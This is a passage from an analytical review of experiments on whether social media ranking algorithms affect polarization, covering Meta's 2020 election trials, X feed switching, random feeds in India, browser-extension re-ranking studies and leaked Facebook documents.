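*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader trial that could change these conclusions. The researchers plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks, with data collection scheduled for 2026. They will measure attitudes between groups and exposure to online hostility, and compare the results between richer and poorer countries and between more and less democratic ones. *Nature* accepted the study in principle before the main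 data collection began, so publication does not depend on finding an effect. The researchers have run pilots with 894 people in three countries, but are withholding the results so that others can try to predict the outcome of the full trial.

### What the trials can reveal about violence and ranking

None of these trials counted violent acts. The Bosnian trial's questions on warmth and cooperation, and similar questions in the WhatsApp trials, concern hostility that might lead to violence. Participants in the 2020 trial reported whether they had attended a protest or rally, as part of an index of political participation. The index fell by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.090 among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions.

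Even the 2020 trial was far too small to detect an effect on violence. At a rate as high as one attacker per 10,000 users a year, we would expect only about 0.09 attackers over five weeks among the roughly 9,600 people with the six-week offer.

The trials can't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave a platform also lose friends' posts, news and groups. These losses may affect attitudes in opposite directions. In Bosnia, the loss of contact with other ethnic groups may have outweighed any benefit from seeing fewer hostile posts. In the 2020 trial, people who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on a news quiz but seemed slightly better at recognizing false stories. An overall effect near zero therefore does not rule out an effect of ranking.

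People who leave one platform may also spend the time on another. Those who left Facebook in 2020 spent about a quarter of the freed time on Instagram, other social media and news apps. Those who left Instagram spent more than half of it on other apps, nearly all of them social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, so they partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

The people around the participants stayed on the platform. If ranking makes a whole town angrier, someone who quits for a month still hears that anger from neighbours and on television. Views formed over several years may also outlast a month away. Because both those who left and those who stayed live in a society that uses the platform, a trial of individuals can't estimate what would happen if everyone left. Such a trial can, however, test the removal of one feature instead of the whole platform. In other experiments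 from the 2020 project, researchers gave some users a chronological feed, which removed the ranking but kept their friends, news and groups.

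## Experiments that switch the ranking algorithm on or off

Researchers have randomly assigned people to ranked or chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X. An economist gave some users of an Indian video platform randomly chosen posts.

Ranking changed what people saw in all of these trials. Only the trial on X found a change in political opinions, and only when the researchers switched ranking on.

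### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared ranked and chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The trial was part of the same project with Meta as the 2020 deactivation trial. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), published by Princeton SPIA, where Guess teaches. The researchers predicted that a chronological feed would reduce affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge and political participation.

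People used the platforms less when their feeds showed the newest posts first. On Facebook, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, 2023). The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer misreads these figures as a 73% drop in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Participants with the chronological feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

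The mix of posts changed too, though not all in one direction:

| Type of post on Facebook | Average share of the feed | Change in share with a chronological feed | Rough change in the total seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15% | −9% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +69% | +34% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | −55% |

The last column assumes that people see posts in proportion to the time they spend. For example, political posts took up a 15% larger share of a feed that people used 21% less, so people saw about 0.91 times as many of them (1.15 × 0.79). Facebook's ranking therefore showed people more incivility than a chronological feed would have, but less content from unreliable sources. If both kinds of post make people more hostile, the two effects could partly cancel out.

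The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge on either platform. Nor did it change whether people voted.

Guess and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short for attitudes to change, and that results might differ outside the United States. Interference is another possible reason, because the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends read and passed on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* adds that ranking may also affect what people write. If users learn that angry posts do well, they may write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will see those posts too.

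The trial tested one replacement for ranking, a chronological feed, which is rather crude and may also be a poor comparison. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that Facebook's pool of posts works well only with ranking. Without it, people see everything from every page and group they have joined, and accounts that post constantly crowd out the rest.

### Meta's emergency changes

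Meta changed the ranked feed during the trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, and the exact timing and effects of most of them are still not public.

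Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day, November 3, and stayed lower until early March. They argue that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

A rough calculation shows how large that part might be. In the trial, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's. Suppose the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% and did not affect the chronological feed. If they had applied for the whole trial, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or 22% lower. But they could have affected only the last 51 of the trial's 91 days, so the share without them would have been about 32% lower. On these assumptions,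 Facebook's usual ranking also showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but by a smaller margin than the trial found.

These numbers are only a guide because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with two or more reports against them. The 24% also comes from comparing one period with another, so other events around the election could have affected it. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false stories after the vote may have hidden part of the drop.

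The emergency changes could also have affected the polarization results. If they made the ranked feed calmer than usual, they would have reduced any difference in attitudes between the two groups and could have hidden a polarizing effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking. Bagchi and colleagues have no data on attitudes, so they can't show that this happened. The trial's researchers began measuring attitudes about two weeks in, well before the election. Comparing the two groups in October would avoid most of the problem but leave little time for attitudes to change.

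Guess and colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism. They had already acknowledged in their 2023 article that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Meta had said publicly that it was changing its ranking, but the researchers had not discussed this widely, according to Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, in Courthouse News. *Science*, which had published the trial, ran an editorial to draw more attention to the caveat, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

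### Research with the company's permission

Meta had agreed to reject study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, judged the studies rigorous and transparent but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works, notes that Meta paid for the trial and supplied 12 of its co-authors. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two academics on the project, objects to classifying posts with Meta's own software, because outsiders then cannot properly check or repeat the work.

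The researchers registered their plans in advance, which stops them from choosing a convenient analysis later, but Meta made no such commitment about its ranking. Its emergency changes were a response to the election, and there is no sign that it made them to influence the study. Still, Bagchi and colleagues point out that a platform that knows it is being studied could improve its ranking only until the researchers have finished.

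Guess defends working with the companies because they hold the data needed to study users' behaviour. Independent researchers avoid the conflict of interest, but they usually have smaller samples and often have to rely on participants to report which feed they used.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so outside researchers could run a trial without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report one in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the platform, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had mostly or always kept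 to their assigned feed.

Before the trial, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The trial therefore measured the effect of switching ranking on for people used to the chronological feed and, like the Meta trial, the effect of switching it off for people used to the ranked feed.

| Opinion after seven weeks | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched to ranked (580) | Stayed ranked (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
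|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

A few participants did not answer the question about Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

Switching on the ranking algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction on all three subjects. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

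Switching ranking off did not move people back. The estimate on the same index was 0.017 s.d., still in the conservative direction, and its P-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06 s.d. A liberal shift of 0.12 s.d. is therefore very unlikely.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. If switching it off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the two estimates would add up to about zero, but they add up to 0.14, which is nearly three standard errors from zero. This test is needed because finding one significant effect and one insignificant effect does not by itself show that the two differ.

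Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change in either direction. On a measure combining the two, the effect of switching ranking on was −0.004 s.d., with an interval of only about −0.04 to 0.03. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that readers of Twitter's ranked posts did feel worse about the other side right after each post, but that effect may wear off quickly, or single posts may add little to what people already feel. However, an experiment described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) did change affective polarization by moving hostile posts up or down.

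### Followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people start to follow. When users follow accounts they discover in X's ranked feed, posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed. Suppose someone who follows 100 accounts adds ten political activists after seeing them in the ranked feed. If all the accounts post equally often, one post in eleven will still come from those activists after the user switches ranking off.

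The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each participant's ranked and chronological feeds. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feeds and 22% in the chronological feeds, while news organizations wrote 11% of the ranked posts and 27% of the chronological ones. Ranking increased the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0, though liberal posts remained about twice as common in this mostly non-Republican sample.

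Participants who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

The researchers also examined the chronological feed that each participant had, or would have had with ranking switched off, at the end of the seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been using the ranked feed. Some of the ranked feed's influence would therefore have remained after they switched ranking off.

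The evidence for these steps comes from small groups. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and 599 participants in the whole trial ran the extension at the end. The trial also never switched ranking on for a group and then off again. Surveying such a group some weeks later would directly test whether the change in opinion lasts.

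Twitter had made ranking the default years earlier, so many of the people who began on the chronological feed had presumably used the ranked feed before. If its effects were permanent, switching it on again should have changed little, but it did have effects. Perhaps the effects fade over months or years, or the 2023 version favoured different accounts from earlier ones. Either way, the effects described as "persistent" need not be permanent.

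If the same mechanism operates on Facebook, it could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. Their participants had used ranked feeds for years, and a chronological feed would still have shown them posts from the pages and groups they had joined in that time. But nobody has tested this on Facebook, and the mechanism may have been weaker on Instagram. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed only in 2021, after the trial, so its users probably had fewer chances before then to discover new accounts in their feeds.

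The Meta trial's null result is therefore useful evidence about what would happen in the first three months if users lost the ranked feed, but weak evidence about how much ranking had already changed their views.

### How firm the X result is

The estimated effect of switching ranking on is based on just 1,206 people. The 5.5-percentage-point rise in the share who found the investigations into Trump unacceptable amounts to about 32 of the 580 people who switched to the ranked feed. The p-value for the combined index is 0.004, so the shift is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

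These people had also chosen the chronological feed, which most users never do. They were slightly older than the other participants and more likely to be white, have a college degree, and use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that other differences could still matter. For example, someone who turns off a ranked feed because they find it infuriating may react to it more strongly than someone who never thought about the setting.

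The table of opinions gives some support to the explanation based on persistence. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held views close to those of people who had used it all along, as we would expect if ranking had already shifted the regular users' views by about the same amount. But the experiment did not randomize people's original feeds, so the two groups could have similar views for other reasons.

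The effect also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. It is unclear why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the algorithm promoted the posts that drew the most engagement, and that these happened to be conservative in that setting. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought it, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation. In another country or year, the same kind of ranking might move people to the left.

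### Random posts on an Indian video platform

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment run with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop and which has about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the platform showed about 2 million randomly chosen users random posts in their own language, while another 6 million kept their usual ranked feeds. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so the sample was not limited to volunteers.

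The analysis covers 63,041 people with random feeds and 168,773 with ranked ones, far fewer than 8 million, because Kalra kept only Hindi speakers who had viewed at least 200 posts in the month before the baseline ended. Google software scored each post for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts attacked Muslims.

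In the first month, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, about 14 instead of 19. They also spent 35% less time on the platform.

The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the drop in toxic views mainly to lower platform use among people interested in toxic posts. The averages suggest that a change in the mix of posts mattered about as much. People with random feeds viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so they would have viewed 14% fewer toxic posts if the mix had stayed the same. Their toxic views fell by 27%, which means the toxic share of the posts they viewed must have fallen by about 15% (0.73 ÷ 0.86 = 0.85).

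The change in mix mattered even more for the fifth of users who had previously seen the highest proportion of toxic content. Their toxic views fell by 49% and their total views by 23%, so the toxic share of what they viewed fell by about a third. The fifth who had seen the least viewed about 13 toxic posts each in the month, compared with 10 under ranking, because random selection gave everyone something closer to the average feed.

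People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in their viewing, and their chance of sharing a toxic post they had viewed rose by 18%. Kalra concludes that users have largely fixed tastes and seek out what they like. For example, someone who wants to forward two insulting posts a week can do so whether the feed shows them ten or seven, but the proportion they share rises from 20% to 29%.

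The users who had seen the most toxic content also reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total exposure may have fallen by less than it did on TipTop. Only 1% of users got random feeds, too few to give video makers a reason to change what they post. That makes the comparison cleaner, but the trial can't show what would happen if the platform dropped ranking for everyone. If toxic videos then reached fewer people, their makers might produce fewer of them.

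A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. Kalra says the survey could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. But the effects on X were between about 5 and 7 points, so the survey could have missed an effect at the low end of that range. Two of its three waves also took place after the random feeds had ended, when any short-lived change might already have faded.

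### The empty cell for violence

In the grid's row comparing ranking with no ranking, these three trials fill the cells for exposure to content and for attitudes. The cell for violent acts is empty because none of them measured violence. Even the Indian trial was too small to do so. If one user in 10,000 committed an attack each year, we would expect only about six attackers a year among the 63,041 people with random feeds.

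## Experiments that change what the ranking promotes

Instead of replacing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, researchers can change what the ranking promotes, for example so that it promotes fewer hostile posts. Such changes have shifted affective polarization slightly, by about 0.1 standard deviations after a week in a trial on X and by about 0.03 standard deviations in a larger and longer trial on three platforms.

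### Reordering a feed without the company's help

When someone opens X in a web browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's server, which sends them in ranked order. A browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser, can intercept that batch before the page displays it. The extension forwards the text to the researchers' server, where a fast classifier picks out the political posts and a language model scores them. The researchers' server then returns the batch in a new order.

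In the trial on X, each batch held 35 posts, including five ads, and the process added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The control group's posts went through the same process but kept their original order, so both groups had the same delay.

Researchers can reorder feeds with a browser extension without the platform's permission, but they control only part of what people see. The extension does not work in mobile apps, so someone who does half their browsing on a phone gets only about half the treatment. It can reorder only the few dozen posts that the platform sends, unless the researchers add posts from elsewhere. As in the other feed trials, participants' friends and the people who write posts behave much as before. The platform's own model keeps learning from what participants click, so it may start sending them a different mix of posts. A company that adopted the new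 objective would retrain that model, and an extension experiment cannot show what the retrained model would select.

### Hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reported a ten-day trial with 1,256 American X users. *Science* published it in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The detailed figures below come from the 2024 draft, but the effects are about two degrees in both versions. Recruitment ran from July 7 to August 14, 2024, a period that included an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race.

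The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

The trial consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. Both began with three days of unaltered feeds, followed by seven days of treatment.

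In the first experiment, with 727 people, the software moved hostile posts down the feed. The number of places a post fell was its original position times the number of hostile attitudes it expressed times ten, so a post in third place that expressed five fell 150 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day and would seldom have scrolled that far. The treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group.

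In the second experiment, with 529 people, the software inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics. The treatment group saw 23% more hostile posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, where she works, that the team had removed nothing from people's feeds. That is true of both experiments, but the second also added posts rather than only reordering them.

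On the day after the trial, participants rated how warmly they felt toward the opposing party's supporters, from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (95% interval 0.17 to 4.79). The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

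Each result is barely statistically significant, and both shrink slightly, to 1.87 and 2.24 degrees, when the analysis includes everyone who completed the final survey. But the two experiments had different participants and moved attitudes in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted, which would rarely happen by chance. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% said they noticed no effect of the extension.

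The two effects were about equal, although removing 91% of hostile posts should have had about four times the effect of adding 23% if feelings changed in proportion to exposure. Each inserted post may have had a stronger effect because the software drew from the 100 most hostile posts available, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare. In either case, the estimates do not give a reliable figure for the effect of each hostile post.

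The participants were also unusual. They used X on a computer, at least 5% of their feed was political, and two-thirds of them were Democrats. It is unclear how long the effects last or whether they influence voting, according to Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*.

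The researchers also surveyed participants about the other seven attitudes, including support for partisan violence. Neither experiment significantly changed any of them after correction for the number of tests.

### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique to test five alternative ranking algorithms, or rankers, on Facebook, X and Reddit. With the help of expert judges, they chose three from designs that other researchers submitted to their competition. They designed the other two themselves, using text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for testing those two rankers.

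The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 American desktop users. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the five rankers or to the platforms' usual ranking.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
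| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042, significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | −0.011 |
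| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044, significant |

In the researchers' preplanned analysis of all five together, affective polarization fell by 0.027 s.d. (95% interval about −0.051 to −0.003). The measure is an index that combines warmth toward each party with how comfortable people feel having friends from each.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The pooled result has a P-value of about 0.02, but the trial had ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a P-value below 0.005. However, four of the five rankers were meant to reduce polarization, so the researchers did not pick this outcome after seeing the results. All five estimates point the same way, but they share a control group. If that group became more hostile by chance, every ranker would seem to have helped.

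The gap between Add News and Diverse Approval, the most and least effective rankers, is small enough to be due to chance, so the results do not establish which ranker is best. Three of the rankers changed the pool of posts as well as the order. For the two that only reordered posts, the combined estimate is a 0.029 s.d. reduction in polarization, with an interval that just includes zero.

The polarization result averages answers from two surveys, one in the week before the November election and one in January, so it does not measure the effect after six months. About 60% of the answers came from the first survey, when Add News had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit and for one to two weeks on Facebook. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the lasting effect, because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Separate estimates for November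 and January would test that better.

The trial also measured support for political violence by asking participants whether it is ever acceptable to send threats to the other party's leaders and whether violence for political goals is justified. Support rose by 0.020 s.d. (standard error 0.018), which is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about −0.015 to 0.055, which rules out a reduction as large as the one in affective polarization. People can apparently dislike their opponents slightly less without becoming less willing to approve of violence against them. This is consistent with research, acknowledged by Stray and colleagues, that found only a limited link between affective polarization and support for violence.

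### The effects on a common scale

Piccardi and colleagues report their results in degrees, while Stray and colleagues mainly use standard deviations (s.d.). The regression results from the trial on X imply that warmth toward the other party had a standard deviation of about 24 degrees in the first experiment and 21 in the second, so the shifts are about 2.11 ÷ 24 = 0.09 s.d. and 2.48 ÷ 21 = 0.12 s.d. The table compares these shifts with those in two earlier trials that measured affective polarization. Negative numbers mean less polarization.

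| What changed | Time before the survey | Effect (s.d.) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People left Facebook, 2020 | 5 weeks | −0.031 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| X's ranking switched on, 2023 | 7 weeks | −0.004 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Fewer hostile posts on X, 2024 | 1 week | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |
| More hostile posts on X, 2024 | 1 week | +0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Five rankers, pooled, 2024–25 | About 1 to 4 months | −0.027 | −0.05 to 0.00 |

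A reduction of 0.09 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 46th, and a reduction of 0.027 moves them to about the 49th.

Even on this scale, the two re-ranking trials are not fully comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings only toward the other party. In the five-ranker trial, about half of the reduction in polarization came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Feelings toward the other party improved by only about 0.025 s.d., roughly a quarter of the effect in the trial on X.

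The difference in dose may explain much of this gap. Participants in the trial on X kept the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, while those in the five-ranker trial actively used all three platforms for less than nine minutes a day on their computers. The trial on X also hid nearly all hostile posts, a more drastic change than any of the five rankers made. Its estimates may also be too high, as statistically significant results from small trials can be.

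Both teams describe their effects in years of American polarization. Piccardi and colleagues equate theirs with about three years of change, and Walter Quattrociocchi, the computer scientist who also commented on the X on/off trial, told Science Media Centre Spain that a shift of this size is meaningful for that reason. Stray and colleagues equate a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties with two and a half years. (On its own, that fall is not significant at the usual 5% level.)

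As in the 2020 deactivation trial, the effect looks smaller when compared with the whole long-term trend. In the five-ranker trial, the rankers reduced the average gap from about 40 degrees to about 39. If the gap has grown by 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, the total increase is 24 degrees, 16 times the rankers' reduction.

A better argument that small effects matter is that a platform can apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it running. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing partisan hostility shifted ratings by 5.4 degrees on average, but most of those methods were single sessions that someone would have to repeat with each person. They also expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of their rankers, because the ranker would also run on phones, people's friends would share calmer posts, and popular accounts would write more of them.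 This is plausible but untested, and writers might instead learn to produce posts that a classifier scores as compassionate but that anger readers just as much.

A small change in average hostility could also noticeably change the number of extremely hostile people. If hostility follows a bell curve and everyone becomes 0.1 standard deviations less hostile, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average falls from 2.3% to 1.8%, or by about a fifth. With a shift of 0.027 standard deviations, it falls only to 2.1%. But these estimates assume that the most hostile people respond as much as everyone else.

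### What an engagement objective selects

If hostile posts make people colder toward their opponents, ranking posts for engagement will polarize people to the extent that it promotes hostile ones. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) is still the most direct evidence that it does promote them. Twitter's engagement ranking showed users more hostility than a feed based on their stated preferences, so the extra hostility did not simply reflect what they said they wanted.

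The trial on X gives weaker support. Before the treatment, participants liked 4.6% of the hostile political posts they viewed, 5.2% of other political posts and 4.3% of nonpolitical posts. A ranking based on likes would therefore favour political posts, but not hostile ones over other political posts. Participants also reshared hostile posts no more often than other political posts. X's formula includes many other reactions, so its ranking could still favour hostile posts.

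*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that hid toxic posts. Stray and colleagues cite it as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. If so, a company that ranks for engagement has a commercial reason to keep showing toxic posts.

However, changing the ranking objective may cost platforms little money. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, though their trial could have missed a modest change. Stray and colleagues report that their rankers reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.20, but increased use of X by 0.32.

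Those pooled figures seem to describe only two of the five rankers. They are almost identical to the figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. The separate results for X average about 0.13 minutes, not 0.32, because Diverse Approval reduced use there by half a minute. The mismatch is probably because the regression compares people who started on the same schedule, and the control group's schedule matched those two rankers but not the three that started a month later. The polarization estimates come from a simpler regression that doesn't have this problem.

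Stray and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking can benefit society without hurting business. The results for individual rankers partly support this. The ranker "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization, and it increased time spent on X by roughly as much as it reduced time on the other two platforms. But taken together, the five rankers made participants' reported experiences on social media slightly worse, mainly because of two of them, "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes".

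### A feedback loop in the laboratory

The field trials treat each post's popularity as given, but one user's reactions change what the next user sees. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied this feedback loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, using a simple model and experiments in which hundreds of people chose from ranked lists of news articles.

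In the model, a click adds one point to an article's popularity. If the reader also highlights the article, which stands for liking or sharing it, the article gets up to 100 more points. Suppose a moderate article gets 50 clicks and no highlights, while an extreme one gets 10 clicks and one highlight. The moderate article leads 50 to 10 if highlights earn nothing, but the extreme one leads 110 to 50 if a highlight earns 100 points.

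People with extreme views highlighted articles more often, so rewarding highlights in the ranking gave them more influence over the list. Everyone tended to click near the top, so readers with more moderate views clicked on more extreme articles. Personalization added to the effect by giving left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers separate lists. With full personalization, each group's clicks affected only its own list.

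The experiment compared a neutral list with one that combined strong personalization and a strong reward for highlighting. With the second list, people chose more extreme articles, and the choices of left-wing and right-wing readers moved further apart.

Because the researchers changed both features at once, only their simulations can separate the two effects. The reward may also exaggerate what a real platform does. The experiment measured what people clicked, not how they felt about their opponents, so it belongs under exposure in the grid. It adds to the field trials a reason to expect that a trial of isolated users would understate the effect of an engagement objective, because such a trial leaves out most of the loop.

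### From a changed objective to the one in use

The results of the trial on X are compatible with those of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trial, in which a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization. Switching off a ranking algorithm changes the number of hostile posts people see much less than a program designed to find those posts and rank them lower. Gayo Avello, however, describes the X trial as a direct challenge to the earlier one.

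Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the ranked feeds on X. For a rough calculation, suppose they would have made up 8% of a chronological feed. Switching to that feed would reduce them by about 25%, compared with 91% in the experiment. If the effect on feelings were proportional, people would become about 2.11 × 25 ÷ 91 = 0.6 degrees warmer toward the other party, or 0.02 s.d. The trial that switched X's ranking on and off could not have reliably detected an effect that small. The 8% is invented and the effect may not be proportional, but the example shows how hostile posts can influence feelings even if the ranking in use adds few of them.

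The two re-ranking trials therefore show that changing a platform's ranking objective can shift attitudes slightly within weeks or months. They do not measure how much existing objectives have already shifted attitudes, because people in both groups had used ranked feeds before the trials. Any lasting effect of that earlier use would cancel out when the groups were compared, as in the trials of chronological feeds.

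## Leaked and court-released company research

A platform can test a new ranking formula on millions of people, on both phones and computers, and record what each of them sees. Researchers who use browser extensions can do this for only a few thousand volunteers, and only on computers. Facebook has studied extremism and division among its users since at least 2016, but it disclosed little of that work, and most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and lawsuits.

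The best-known leak, often called the Facebook Papers, came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Her lawyers gave redacted copies of internal documents to Congress, and a group of news organizations obtained them, as Saaliq and Pathi (2021) explain in the Associated Press story *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India*. The *Wall Street Journal* had begun a series on the documents a month earlier.

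Company documents contain several kinds of evidence, listed here from the most causal weight to the least:

| Kind of evidence | What the company does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized product test | Gives some users a changed ranking formula while others keep the old one | The effect of the change on whatever the company measured |
| User survey | Asks users about their feeds, for example after a change | Whether opinions shifted, but not why |
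| Test account | Opens a new account and records what the platform offers it | What the system can show to one person |
| Descriptive analysis | Counts something, such as how people came to join a group | How common it is |
| Staff opinion | Warns executives in a slide or memo | What employees believed and what executives had heard |

### The 2018 change to the News Feed

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family, which the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). He said research had found that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being. According to internal memos described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined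 through 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

Under the new point system, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a fuller reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the angry emoji earned the same 5 points as the other reactions. If a comment is worth 30 likes, the angry accusation in the invented example would score 1.58 and the post about the library's opening hours would score 0.50.

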